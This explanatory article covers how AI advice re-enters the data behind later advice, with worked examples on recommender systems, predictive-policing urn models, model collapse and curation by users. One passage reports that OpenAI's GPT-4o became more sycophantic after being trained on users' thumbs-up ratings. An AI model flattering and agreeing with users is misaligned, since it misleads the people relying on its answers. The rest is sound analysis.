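# How AI advice feeds back into the data behind later advice

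## How recorded advice returns as data

AI systems base their advice on stored data, such as past purchases, published text, users' ratings and the results of earlier decisions. People who follow the advice produce more data of the same kinds, and the systems use some of it for later advice. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. Much of their work concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, songs, routes or posts, and newer studies cover chatbots and coding assistants. They worry that later advice will become more like earlier advice, and that the range of answers will narrow and not widen again. Whether this happens depends a great deal on where the rest of the data comes from.

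*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback cycle in recommender systems. Developers train the system on users' choices, the system influences what users choose next, and those choices are used in the next round of training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle for large language models, which learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn the users' beliefs again.

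### Four steps and four routes

The cycle has four steps: advice, adoption, recording and reuse. The system gives a recommendation or an answer. Some people act on it, and the adoption rate is the share of choices that follow the advice. In a simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), an adoption rate of 0.2 means that a simulated shopper takes, on average, one item in five from the recommended list. The resulting choice, text, rating or outcome then enters the record, the stored data from which the system's later advice comes. Finally, the record shapes new advice, either because developers retrain the model on it (each retraining is called a retraining round) or because the system looks up old entries while it answers.

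Advice feeds back into later advice only if it changes what gets recorded. People act on weather forecasts, and each day's rainfall is added to the data behind later forecasts, but the forecasts don't affect the rain. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. If new data arrive independently of the system's decisions, retraining on them creates no feedback loop through the model, however often it happens.

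Advice can return as data by several routes. One is through logs of user choices, which can return within hours. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses these reactions to train a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. Training for the highest score therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new versions of Composer, the company's model for longer coding tasks, as often as every five hours. Both accounts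 document the whole cycle in a commercial product and give figures for acceptance and user satisfaction, but neither gives figures for whether the suggested code became more alike.

Advice also returns, more slowly, through published text. Someone asks a chatbot for help with an article and posts the result, and a developer later collects the page as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give an example with photographs in *Data Feedback Loops*. Some users let a model tag their pictures before posting them, others tag by hand, and the developer collects both kinds for the next version. They also mention that Google researchers began to watermark their translation model's output because they worried about training the model on its own online translations.

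The web already contains plenty of AI text that could return as data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share was roughly 35 percent among newly published websites by mid-2025. The estimates differ partly because the first covers every page in a crawl, including old ones, while the second covers only new sites. Neither measures the share of AI text in any model's training set, and not all of the text is advice. A developer who favours prominent sites would collect less AI text, since Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages at the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent at the least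 connected.

Developers can use people's ratings of AI answers to train models. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added these ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The company later wrote that this and other changes combined may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. These ratings are part of the feedback loop to the extent that earlier AI answers have shaped what users now like.

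Stored answers can influence later replies without any retraining, because a system that searches a database or the web while composing a reply may find text that an AI system wrote earlier. According to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, ChatGPT's replies have drawn on Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Since Grokipedia comes from another company, this example doesn't show how often ChatGPT finds its own past answers.

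### One record and two kinds of user

Suppose a company keeps a record of 100 past projects, of which 60 used tool A and 40 used tool B. Its assistant always recommends A because A is the more common choice. Staff follow the recommendation in half of their projects, an adoption rate of 0.5. The company adds new projects to the record in batches of 100.

What happens next depends on the other half. Perhaps these people go on choosing as before, 60 percent A and 40 percent B, whatever the record contains. Their choices are independent data, that is, data that people produce without influence from the system's advice. The share of A in each new batch is then

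0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The record is 70 percent A after one batch and 78 percent after nine, and it keeps rising towards 80 percent without passing it.

Or perhaps the other half copy the record's current share of A, which we can call s. A new batch then has a share of 0.5 + 0.5s, which is larger than s whenever s is below 1. The first new batch is again 80 percent A, but the next is 85 percent and the one after that 87.5. The record reaches 86 percent after nine batches and about 95 percent after ninety-nine, and it settles only at 100 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take about 2,000 batches, because the old entries stay in the record and dilute the new ones. If the company kept only the latest batch, tool B's share would halve every round, from 40 percent to 20, 10 and 5.

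If the assistant is withdrawn after nine batches, when the record holds 1,000 projects, everyone then chooses as the unadvised half did. With independent users, new batches return to 60 percent A, and the share of A in the record falls to 69 percent after 1,000 more projects and to about 62 percent after 9,000 more. Copying users choose A at the rate they find in the record, 86 percent, so on average each new batch leaves that rate unchanged. Chance may move it up or down a little, but nothing pulls it back to 60 percent.

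With independent users, the advice moved the record a limited distance, and the record drifted back once the advice stopped. This is a bounded shift. Copying users produce a ratchet effect, a shift that the loop reinforces and that does not reverse by itself. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had used the term for criminal profiling. The size of the shift does not distinguish the two. At an adoption rate of 0.9, independent users would bring the record to 96 percent A, and it would still drift back afterwards. With copying users, the record would stay at 70 percent even if the company withdrew the assistant after a single batch.

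A modest amount of independent data is enough to prevent a complete ratchet. If half the staff follow the assistant, a quarter copy the record and a quarter choose for themselves, the record settles near 87 percent instead of 100. If the assistant is then removed, the choices of those who decide for themselves gradually bring the record back to 60 percent. A complete ratchet therefore requires every choice to depend on the advice or the record, which is a strong condition.

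Researchers also use two terms for more severe outcomes. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on model outputs lose rare cases, and later quality. In lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues study, one belief or option dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

How the assistant turns its record into advice also matters. With top-answer output, the system always gives the answer its model rates most likely, so a 60 percent majority for A leads it to recommend A every time. With sampled output, it would give each answer as often as its model rates it likely, recommending A in 60 percent of cases and B in 40. Each batch would then be 60 percent A on average, with either kind of user, and the record would have no tendency to move. In a similar example from Taori and Hashimoto, a set of photographs of female healthcare workers has twice as many nurses as doctors and no visual clue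 to tell them apart. A model with top-answer output labels every new photograph "nurse", while one with sampled output labels two-thirds of them "nurse" and so keeps the original proportion.

Some loops counteract change. An assistant that recommended whichever tool was rarer would keep the record near an even split. Engineers call this a balancing loop, as opposed to a reinforcing one. Pagan and colleagues caution that the type of loop does not determine the outcome, since a reinforcing loop can also settle at a stable point, and they prefer to ask where that point lies. In one of their simulations of a recommender platform, users left if they received no recommendation, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size, much as copying users follow the record. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and stayed there. In another simulation, the system initially underestimated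 one group's interests, and new click data corrected the error almost completely.

### Measuring diversity

Individual diversity (how varied one person's choices or ideas are) and collective diversity (how varied the whole population's are) can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each use a different tool, and a recommender persuades all of them to use the same eleventh tool half of the time. Each person now uses two tools instead of one, but the eleventh tool accounts for half of all uses, and each of the other ten for a twentieth. Barlacchi and colleagues examine this combination of higher individual diversity and lower collective diversity, which the literature on recommender systems calls the diversity paradox.

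Researchers measure such changes in several ways, which the tool record of 60 A and 40 B can illustrate. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the options, where p is each option's share. For the tool record this gives 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits, just under the maximum of 1 bit for two options. A more intuitive measure is the chance that two random entries differ when each is drawn from the full record. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, here 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48.

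The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the entries are spread across the options. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of counts, taken in both orders, divided by the product of 2, the square of the number of options, and the average count. For the tool record, that is (20 + 20) / (2 × 2² × 50) = 0.10. Unlike the other measures, the Gini coefficient rises as diversity falls.

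| Record | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two entries differ | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 A, 40 B | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 80 A, 20 B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100 A, 0 B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the ten people share an eleventh tool, the chance that two entries differ rises from 0 to 0.5 within each person's record and falls from 0.9 to 0.725 across the population.

The result can depend on which items are counted. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a person's Gini coefficient using only the items that person has consumed. Someone who bought one item ten times and someone who bought ten items once each therefore both score 0, the value for perfect evenness. A falling individual Gini coefficient means that a person is spreading purchases more evenly over the items they buy, but not necessarily that they tried anything new.

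### Similar answers without a loop

A drop in diversity is weak evidence of a feedback loop on its own. If a million people ask one chatbot the same question, they will get similar answers and their work may become more alike, even if the developer never retrains the model and the chatbot never looks up an old reply. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, but found no significant loss of variety in style as AI text spread. Habits shared by today's models would be enough to produce that similarity without any reuse of earlier advice. Evidence of a loop has to show that later advice changed because earlier advice had entered the record, ideally by comparing a model trained on that record with one trained on the same record without the entries influenced by advice.

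Few studies can observe all of this at once. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether real users and companies meet them. Simulations can cover many rounds of retraining at any adoption rate, but the researcher specifies how the simulated people behave. Experiments that retrain actual models show how those models respond to their own outputs, though only in a data mix the experimenter chose. Experiments with people can establish that advice changes choices, but they are usually short and often use a system that does not learn from the participants. Researchers who observe deployed systems see real use but have trouble ruling out other causes. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to follow the loop, researchers would need to know, for each cycle, what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company then retrained the system. Platforms own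 most of these data and rarely make them public.

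## Theory: records that grow only where the advice pointed

The feedback loop can run without software. *Against Prediction* (Harcourt, 2007) describes police who search members of one group more often because past arrests suggest that the group offends more. The extra searches lead to extra arrests, which enter the statistics that police cite to justify still more searches. Harcourt defines the resulting ratchet effect as a "disproportionality that grows over time", meaning a widening gap between a group's share of all offenders and its share of the people arrested and punished.

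Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells his numerical example. In a city of a million residents, a minority of 200,000 offends at a rate of 8 percent and the majority at 6 percent. If the police search 10,000 residents at random, they search about 2,000 from the minority and find 160 offenders, and search 8,000 from the majority and find 480. The minority makes up 25 percent of the people caught, which is also its share of all offenders. If the police instead aim 4,000 of the searches at the minority, they catch 320 minority offenders and 360 others. The total caught rises by 6 percent, from 640 to 680, and the minority's share of it rises from 25 to 47 percent.

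The ratchet begins when the police use that 47 percent to plan the next round. If they give the minority 47 percent of the searches, it will make up 54 percent of the people caught. If they keep matching searches to the previous round's arrests, its share will rise to 61 percent and then 68. The ratio of minority to majority arrests grows by a third each round because the minority's offending rate, 8 percent, is a third higher than the majority's 6 percent. If both groups offended at the same rate, the ratio would stay wherever the police had first put it. A group that received 40 percent of the searches would supply 40 percent of the arrests, even if it committed only 20 percent of the offences, so the police's division of searches would appear justified.

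Some of Harcourt's reviewers doubted that people would behave this way. Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, objects that the argument assumes no deterrence. If searches did deter people, the searched group would offend less and the police would find less by searching them. He also thinks Harcourt's police make an obvious logical mistake, since by their own reasoning they should search only the higher-offending group from the start instead of shifting towards it round by round. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, replies that the ratchet depends on "slavish reliance on biased data". Police could give such data less weight or, better, collect an unbiased sample. She adds that Harcourt later acknowledged that the effect does not fit a theory in which offenders and police act rationally.

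The point about deterrence applies to software as much as to people, because patrols that prevent crime would weaken the loop whether a person or a program planned them. The point about logic is weaker for software. A program that developers wrote to distribute searches in proportion to past arrests will make the "mistake" Margalioth describes in every round. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) later extended his argument to the risk-assessment tools used in criminal sentencing.

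Harcourt and Barnes have similar views on the remedy. Harcourt writes that researchers can compare the groups' underlying offending rates only when police search at random, and he ends the book by recommending random searches, which would supply independent data. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, agrees with the remedy but thinks Harcourt gives the loop too much blame, since Americans associated blackness with crime long before anyone used statistical profiles. A lopsided arrest record is therefore not enough to show that a loop produced it.

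### Drawing patrols from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, put the cycle into mathematical form. They were interested in PredPol, a program that uses past incidents to predict where police should patrol, and whose use in Oakland Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated. Their model has two areas, A and B, one officer, and an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and a black ball for one in B. Each day has three steps:

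1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area that the colour stands for.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds a ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

The urn represents the record and each draw represents the advice, which the officer always follows. The advice is sampled, so an area with 60 percent of the balls gets 60 percent of the patrols on average. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. The model assumes, generously to the police, that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at exactly its true rate, so any error in the record must come from the feedback loop.

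Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. After the first discovery, it holds two balls of one colour and one of the other. After the second, it holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with a probability of one third. After 100 discoveries, every possible split is still equally likely. The red share settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less, but the level at which it settles is random.

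For an urn that starts with r red and b black balls, the long-run red share is a random draw from the Beta(r, b) distribution. Its density at a share x is proportional to x^(r−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), and its average is r/(r+b). The crime rate does not affect this distribution. A lower rate only slows the process by adding days without a discovery.

A police force that starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B will therefore end up sending 60 percent of its patrols to A on average, when the right share is 50 percent. In about 19 cases out of 20, the share will lie between 50 and 70 percent. Starting with 600 and 400 incidents narrows that range to between 57 and 63 percent, so a larger record makes the outcome more predictable but less likely to be right. Ensign and colleagues point out that if the officer ignored the urn and tossed a fair coin each morning, the discoveries in the two areas would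 approach equal numbers.

### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose that an officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. From an urn with equal numbers of each colour, A receives 10/21 of the new balls, or 47.6 percent, which is its correct share. Once the urn reflects this share, the officer visits A on only 47.6 percent of days and also finds less there per visit, so A's share of the new balls drops to 45.2 percent. The difference in crime is counted twice because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds.

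The mix of colours in the urn can settle only where new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in it. With unequal crime rates, that happens only when one colour makes up the whole urn. Using a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100 percent with probability 1, whatever the starting record. Even if A began with 900 of 1,000 incidents, B's share of patrols would still approach 100 percent. The loop therefore ranks the two areas correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

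This result also shows that sampled output does not keep a record stable if some recommendations produce entries more often than others. In the example of the company with two tools, sampled output left the record with no tendency to move because each project added one entry whichever tool the staff used. But a patrol adds an entry only if it finds something, and patrols find something more often in B.

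The theorem gives the end point but not the speed. The speed depends on the chances of adding each colour, which are in the ratio 10 × A's count to 11 × B's count. Each time B's count grows by 1.1 percent, A's grows by about 1 percent, so A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 100 incidents, B has twice as many as A only when B's count reaches 204,800 and A's reaches 102,400. One officer making one patrol a day would need about 7,900 years to record that many, and a force making 1,000 patrols a day would need about eight. A's share would fall to 10 percent only after B's count passed three trillion.

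For areas this similar, the runaway result matters little in practice as long as the police keep all their old records. It matters more when the crime rates are further apart. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, A's count grows only as the cube root of B's, and from the same start B makes up 90 percent of the record after 2,800 more incidents.

Discarding old data also speeds up the process. If the police planned each round from only the latest batch of incidents, as in the continuation of Harcourt's example, the ratio of B to A would grow by a tenth with every batch, even at rates of 10 and 11 percent, and would reach nine to one after about 23 batches. Real software may well discard old data, since recent crime is a better guide to current conditions. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol in their simulations on only the previous 180 days of incidents.

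### Residents' reports as independent data

Police also learn about crime from residents' calls, which come from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn, giving each reported incident a weight of w and each discovered one a weight of 1 − w. The true crime rates in A and B are a and b, with b the larger. To begin with, residents report incidents at these same rates.

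If A's share of the urn is x, an average day adds (1 − w)xa + wa to A's side and (1 − w)(1 − x)b + wb to B's. The urn comes to rest where A's part of these additions equals x. This condition is a quadratic equation, and its stable solution is

x = v − √(v² − wa / ((1 − w)(b − a))),

where v = 1/2 + w(a + b) / (2(1 − w)(b − a)).

With equal weights, w = 1/2, the weights cancel and v = b/(b − a). For rates of 10 and 11 percent, v = 0.11/0.01 = 11, and the term subtracted under the root is 0.10/0.01 = 10. Area A's long-run share of patrols is 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464, or 46.4 percent, instead of the 47.6 percent that its crime warrants. For rates of 10 and 30 percent, v = 1.5 and A's share is 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5) = 0.177, or 17.7 percent, instead of 25 percent.

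At a share of 17.7 percent, an average day adds 0.5 × 0.177 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.059 to A's side and 0.5 × 0.823 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.273 to B's. A's part of the 0.332 total is again 17.7 percent, which confirms the second figure.

The same formula gives A's long-run share of patrols for other weights:

| Weight of residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
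| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 24.0% |
| 1 (the correct share) | 47.6% | 25.0% |

Giving the reports any positive weight replaces the runaway with a bounded shift in the shares. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports reduce the error without removing it, but at rates of 10 and 11 percent with equal weights, the remaining error is little more than one percentage point. The error is large where the areas differ a lot, which is also where they say predicting crime is most useful. The shares also approach their limit much sooner than in the urn without reports. If the shares started equal at these rates, A's share would typically be within one percentage point of 46.4 percent by the time the record had grown tenfold.

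All this assumes that residents report crime accurately. Ensign and colleagues doubt it, since reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and they suspect that patrols influence it too. Biased reports can distort the record considerably even when they are given little weight. Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas but that A's residents report only half as much of it as B's. A's share of the record then settles at one third for any weight on the reports above zero. This happens because, with equal crime rates, the officer's discoveries on average match the proportions already in the record, so the reports alone determine where it ends up. Adding independent data moves a record towards those data, so it helps only to the extent that they are accurate.

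### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no outside data. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and records the crime only if the second ball has the other colour. A larger share of discoveries therefore goes unrecorded in areas the officer visits more often.

Suppose the crime rate is 10 percent in both areas and 90 percent of the balls are red, the color for A. In 1,000 days the officer makes about 900 visits to A and discovers about 90 crimes there, compared with about 10 crimes in 100 visits to B. Nine in ten second balls are red, so the officer discards nine in ten of the discoveries in A and one in ten of those in B. That leaves about nine discoveries in each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

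It also works for unequal rates. If A's share of the urn is x, the chance of recording a new crime on a given day is x × a × (1 − x) in A and (1 − x) × b × x in B. The factor x(1 − x) cancels when we divide one by the other, so new entries arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the value of x. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, A's share of the record approaches 47.6 percent, which is the correct share.

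In the example, this method makes the officer throw away 82 of 100 discoveries, and the waste grows as the patrols become more lopsided. An alternative is to keep every discovery and divide it by the chance that the officer would visit that area. The paper compares this with a standard method from survey statistics. Ninety discoveries divided by 0.9 and ten divided by 0.1 both come to 100. Neither version can correct the data for an area that police never visit. The paper filters only the discoveries, because residents' reports don't depend on where the officer went.

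The correction changes only the data that go into a program, so a police force could use it without seeing how the program works. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulations, each covering a year. Without the correction, the share of patrols going to each area varied wildly between runs and didn't approach the correct value. With it, the shares were still noisy but varied around the correct value. The simulated officers discovered crime at the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if real officers don't.

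### Lenders, employers and other advisers

An employer that uses a hiring program learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Lenders see repayments only from people who received loans, and parole boards see reoffending only among prisoners they released. Ensign and colleagues say the urn's problem could arise in all three cases. How much of the result applies to these cases depends on how the adviser uses its record.

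The draw from the urn depends on the number of incidents found, and the model does not track how many patrols it took to find them. An adviser that divided successes by attempts would avoid the double counting. Ninety discoveries in 900 patrols and ten in 100 are both 10 percent, so A would no longer get more patrols just for having more discoveries. A lender that compares repayment rates already divides successes by attempts, so the proof about the urn does not apply to it directly.

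Such an adviser can still go wrong if it always recommends the option with the best success rate so far. Take an assistant that chooses between two tools, where tool A works in 60 percent of projects and tool B in 70 percent. It tries each once. The probability that A works and B fails is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. B's recorded success rate is then 0, while A's will always stay above 0, so the assistant recommends A from then on. If the staff always follow its advice, nobody tries B again. Thousands of further projects would make the estimate for A very accurate but add nothing about B. In the urn model, the officer still visits the neglected area sometimes, so the data needed to correct the record keep coming in, however slowly.

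The assistant's mistake is easier to undo than a lender's. If a few staff use B anyway, their results enter the record and eventually show that B works more often. Nobody can do the same for a rejected applicant, because a loan that was never made has no repayment history to record or reweight. The bank would have to approve some applicants its model rejects, and accept the losses, to find out how often the model is wrong about them.

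## Theory: retraining on recorded answers

In the urn model, officers add an incident to the record only when they find one. A model that tags photographs or answers questions has no such check. Its answers can enter the record whether they are right or wrong, and the next model learns from them as if people had written them.

Answers can narrow in this way because the model always gives its most likely answer, because rare answers disappear by chance, or because users keep only the answers they like. Independent data helps in all three cases, but the amount needed varies widely.

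### Always giving the most likely answer

Suppose the record in Taori and Hashimoto's example of indistinguishable healthcare workers holds 200 photographs labelled "nurse" and 100 labelled "doctor", and users let the model label 300 more. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it labels all 300 "nurse", and the share of "nurse" labels in the record rises from 67 to 83 percent (500 of 600). Another 300 labels produced this way would raise the share to 89 percent, and it would keep rising towards 100. If the model instead samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it labels about 200 of the first 300 "nurse", and the share stays at about 67 percent.

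Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the model's answers can drift if some people go on labelling photographs by hand. In each round, people add m examples, the model adds k, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. The limit depends on the model's calibration error, δ, which is the largest gap that can arise between a share in the training data and the same share in the model's answers. A tagger that learns from 67 percent nurses and then labels 69 percent of photographs "nurse" is off by two percentage points. However many rounds pass, the share in the model's answers stays within

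(m + k)/m × δ

of the share in the human labels. If people and the model add equally many examples (k = m), the limit is 2δ. If the model adds nine for every human one (k = 9m), it is 10δ. For a calibration error of two points, that means a drift of at most 4 or 20 points.

The formula comes from finding where the drift stops. Suppose the record is already off by x. The model's answers are then off by at most x + δ and the new human labels are not off, so a new batch is off by at most k/(m + k) × (x + δ). The record stops drifting when this equals x, at x = kδ/m. The model's answers are then off by kδ/m + δ, the limit above. Reaching that limit can take many rounds. If the record starts with 300 labels and each round adds 150 from people and 150 from the model, the answers are off by at most 1.25δ after one round and 1.66δ after ten.

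In the example of nurses and doctors, the theorem gives no useful limit when the model outputs only its top answer. If 51 percent of the people in its data are nurses, the model labels everyone a nurse, so δ is close to 50 points and the limit, which is twice δ, is close to 100. Sampled output keeps δ small if the model has learned the shares well. Some models that give only their top answer also behave like samplers. A classifier that has fitted its training data perfectly may give each new photograph the label of the training photograph it most resembles, and two-thirds of those are labeled "nurse". For this claim, Taori and Hashimoto rely on a conjecture from earlier work, distributional generalization, and point out that nobody had shown it to hold for language models.

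The theorem also assumes that the m human examples are independent data in the original proportions. Without those examples, there is no limit. It assumes too that the advice doesn't change which questions come up, which is plausible for a photo tagger, since it hardly affects what people photograph, but less so for a shopping assistant. Finally, it assumes that the calibration error doesn't grow as the record does, which Taori and Hashimoto consider reasonable but not guaranteed.

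### Losing rare answers by chance

When a model samples its answers, each answer's share of the record stays the same only on average. Suppose a model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the record, and the next model learns only from n answers sampled this way. By chance, some answers will make up a larger share of the sample than of the record. The next model learns these new shares, and nothing in the process restores the original ones.

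We can measure how fast variety disappears by tracking the chance that two randomly drawn entries differ. If we draw one entry from the new record, put it back and draw again, we get the same entry twice with probability 1/n, in which case the draws cannot differ. Otherwise we have two separate answers from the last model, which differ as often as two entries drawn this way from the previous record. On average, the chance that two entries differ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, it halves in about 69 rounds, because 0.99^69 is about 0.50. With a million answers per round, halving takes about 693,000 rounds.

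Eventually only one answer is left, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its starting share. So the record of nurses and doctors would end up all doctors a third of the time. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

Rare answers usually disappear first. An answer with a 1 percent share has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 draws, compared with about one in 38,000 for an answer with a 10 percent share. Once an answer is missing from the record, the model never produces it again.

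Keeping all the old data almost completely stops the loss of variety. If each round adds 100 answers to a record that started with 100 entries, the first batch makes up half of the record, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the luck of each new batch matters less and less. The proportion of variety lost in a round is the square of the new batch's share, divided by 100. Over all rounds, the loss comes to (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)/100. The sum in brackets never exceeds 0.645, so the record loses about 0.6 percent of its variety however long the process runs, even though the original entries' share of it shrinks towards zero.

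Independent entries also help when the developer discards old data. The table shows the average variety left, measured by the chance that two entries differ. These figures are calculated assuming that the independent entries come from a population with the original shares.

| Data behind each new model | Variety left after 69 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs of the last model | 50% | 0% |
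| 99 outputs and 1 new independent entry | 71% | 66% |
| 90 outputs and 10 new independent entries | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier entries and 100 new outputs | 99% | 99% |

Ten independent entries would preserve about 95 percent even if they came with 990 outputs instead of 90. Protection against chance depends mainly on the number of independent entries. In Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, their share matters instead, because the model's error can point in the same direction every round and so doesn't average out. Keeping old data doesn't fix that kind of error. The company whose staff copied its record kept every old project, and the record still moved towards 100 percent tool A.

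### The dispute over model collapse

Whether model collapse is inevitable depends partly on what developers do with old data. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) describe three possibilities from earlier research. Shumailov and colleagues found that models collapsed when each learned only from the previous model's outputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let generated data accumulate alongside the original data, and the error stayed bounded. Kazdan and colleagues also let data accumulate but, because computing power is limited, trained each model on a subset of fixed size.

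Vu and colleagues consider the last of these the closest to practice, and they consider full replacement impractical. Where the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi disclosed their training data, later versions of the models often reused datasets from earlier ones. In the simple model above, training on a random subset adds a second round of sampling, which at most roughly doubles the small loss of variety.

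They also cite a claim by Dey and Donoho that when data accumulates, the error grows by a factor of at most π²/6, about 1.64, for models in general. The same number appears in the calculation above. A first sample of 100 human entries has on average 1 percent less variety than the population it came from, and all later rounds bring the total loss to 1.64 percent.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports proofs that mixing in real data mitigates collapse for linear models, Gaussian models, kernel methods and several other standard methods. Other recent theory is less reassuring. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under regularity conditions (technical restrictions on the model and the data). *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more human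 data is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the healthcare labels always come from a top-answer model and people supply the rest. The share of nurses settles at 66.70 percent instead of 66.67, and adding more data in the same mix doesn't remove the difference. The model has stopped improving, but its error stays at 0.03 percentage points. Dohmatob's result and Gerstgrasser's can both be right, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

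On this evidence, collapse into a useless model does not look inevitable. It would happen only if developers threw away nearly all their human data, or if models made the same error every round with too little human data to correct it. Some lasting loss of accuracy seems more plausible. A dataset the size of the web is too large for chance to remove common answers, but it may contain only a handful of pages on an obscure subject that people wrote independently.

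The simple model of shares also has limits as a guide. *Model non-collapse* (2025) works out the best accuracy anyone could guarantee when estimating such shares over repeated rounds, but warns that the results do not directly apply in practice. One reason is that they require about as many samples as there are possible answers, and for whole sentences that number is astronomically large.

Most of this theory concerns one model learning from itself, but Vu and colleagues analyse several developers who each start with some private data and then train on a public pool of everyone's outputs. In the simplest case, where all the starting datasets are equally informative, taking half the training data from the pool halves the average gap between any two models' answers, and the gap then stays at that size. If all the training data come from the pool, the gap disappears. Each model can also learn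 from the others about subjects missing from its own data.

### Selection by users

People don't publish every answer they get. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the next model is trained on data selected this way.

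In the paper's model, the user sees K outputs, each with a score r that measures how much people like it. The user picks one, and the chance of picking a given output is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs. The next AI model learns to produce outputs in the same proportions as the picks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose there are two styles of picture, A and B, and the first model produces equal numbers of each. Users see two pictures at a time and choose A two times out of three when they see one of each. If p is the share of A, both pictures are A with probability p², and the user sees one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of A among the picks is therefore

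p² + 2/3 × 2p(1 − p).

Starting from 50 percent, this gives style A a share of 58 percent after one round, 66 after two, 86 after five and 98 after ten. Style A would also become dominant if it started at 10 percent, whereas always outputting the top answer would have favoured B, the more common style at the start.

Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. The average stops rising only when the variance is zero, which means every remaining output is as popular as the most popular ones were at the start. Outputs tied for most popular keep their original proportions to one another, so selection removes only outputs that people like less. The proof assumes unlimited samples, so it doesn't account for outputs lost by chance.

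The average can rise even if some users end up worse off. If users choose A two times out of three, all of them may slightly prefer A, or a third of them may always want B. The calculation is the same either way, but in the second case a third of the users end up with a model that no longer produces what they want.

Ferbach and colleagues also compare selection with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of selection give the same result as this method with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the equivalent penalty weakens with every round. Developers who collect popular pictures as training data may be training for popularity without intending to.

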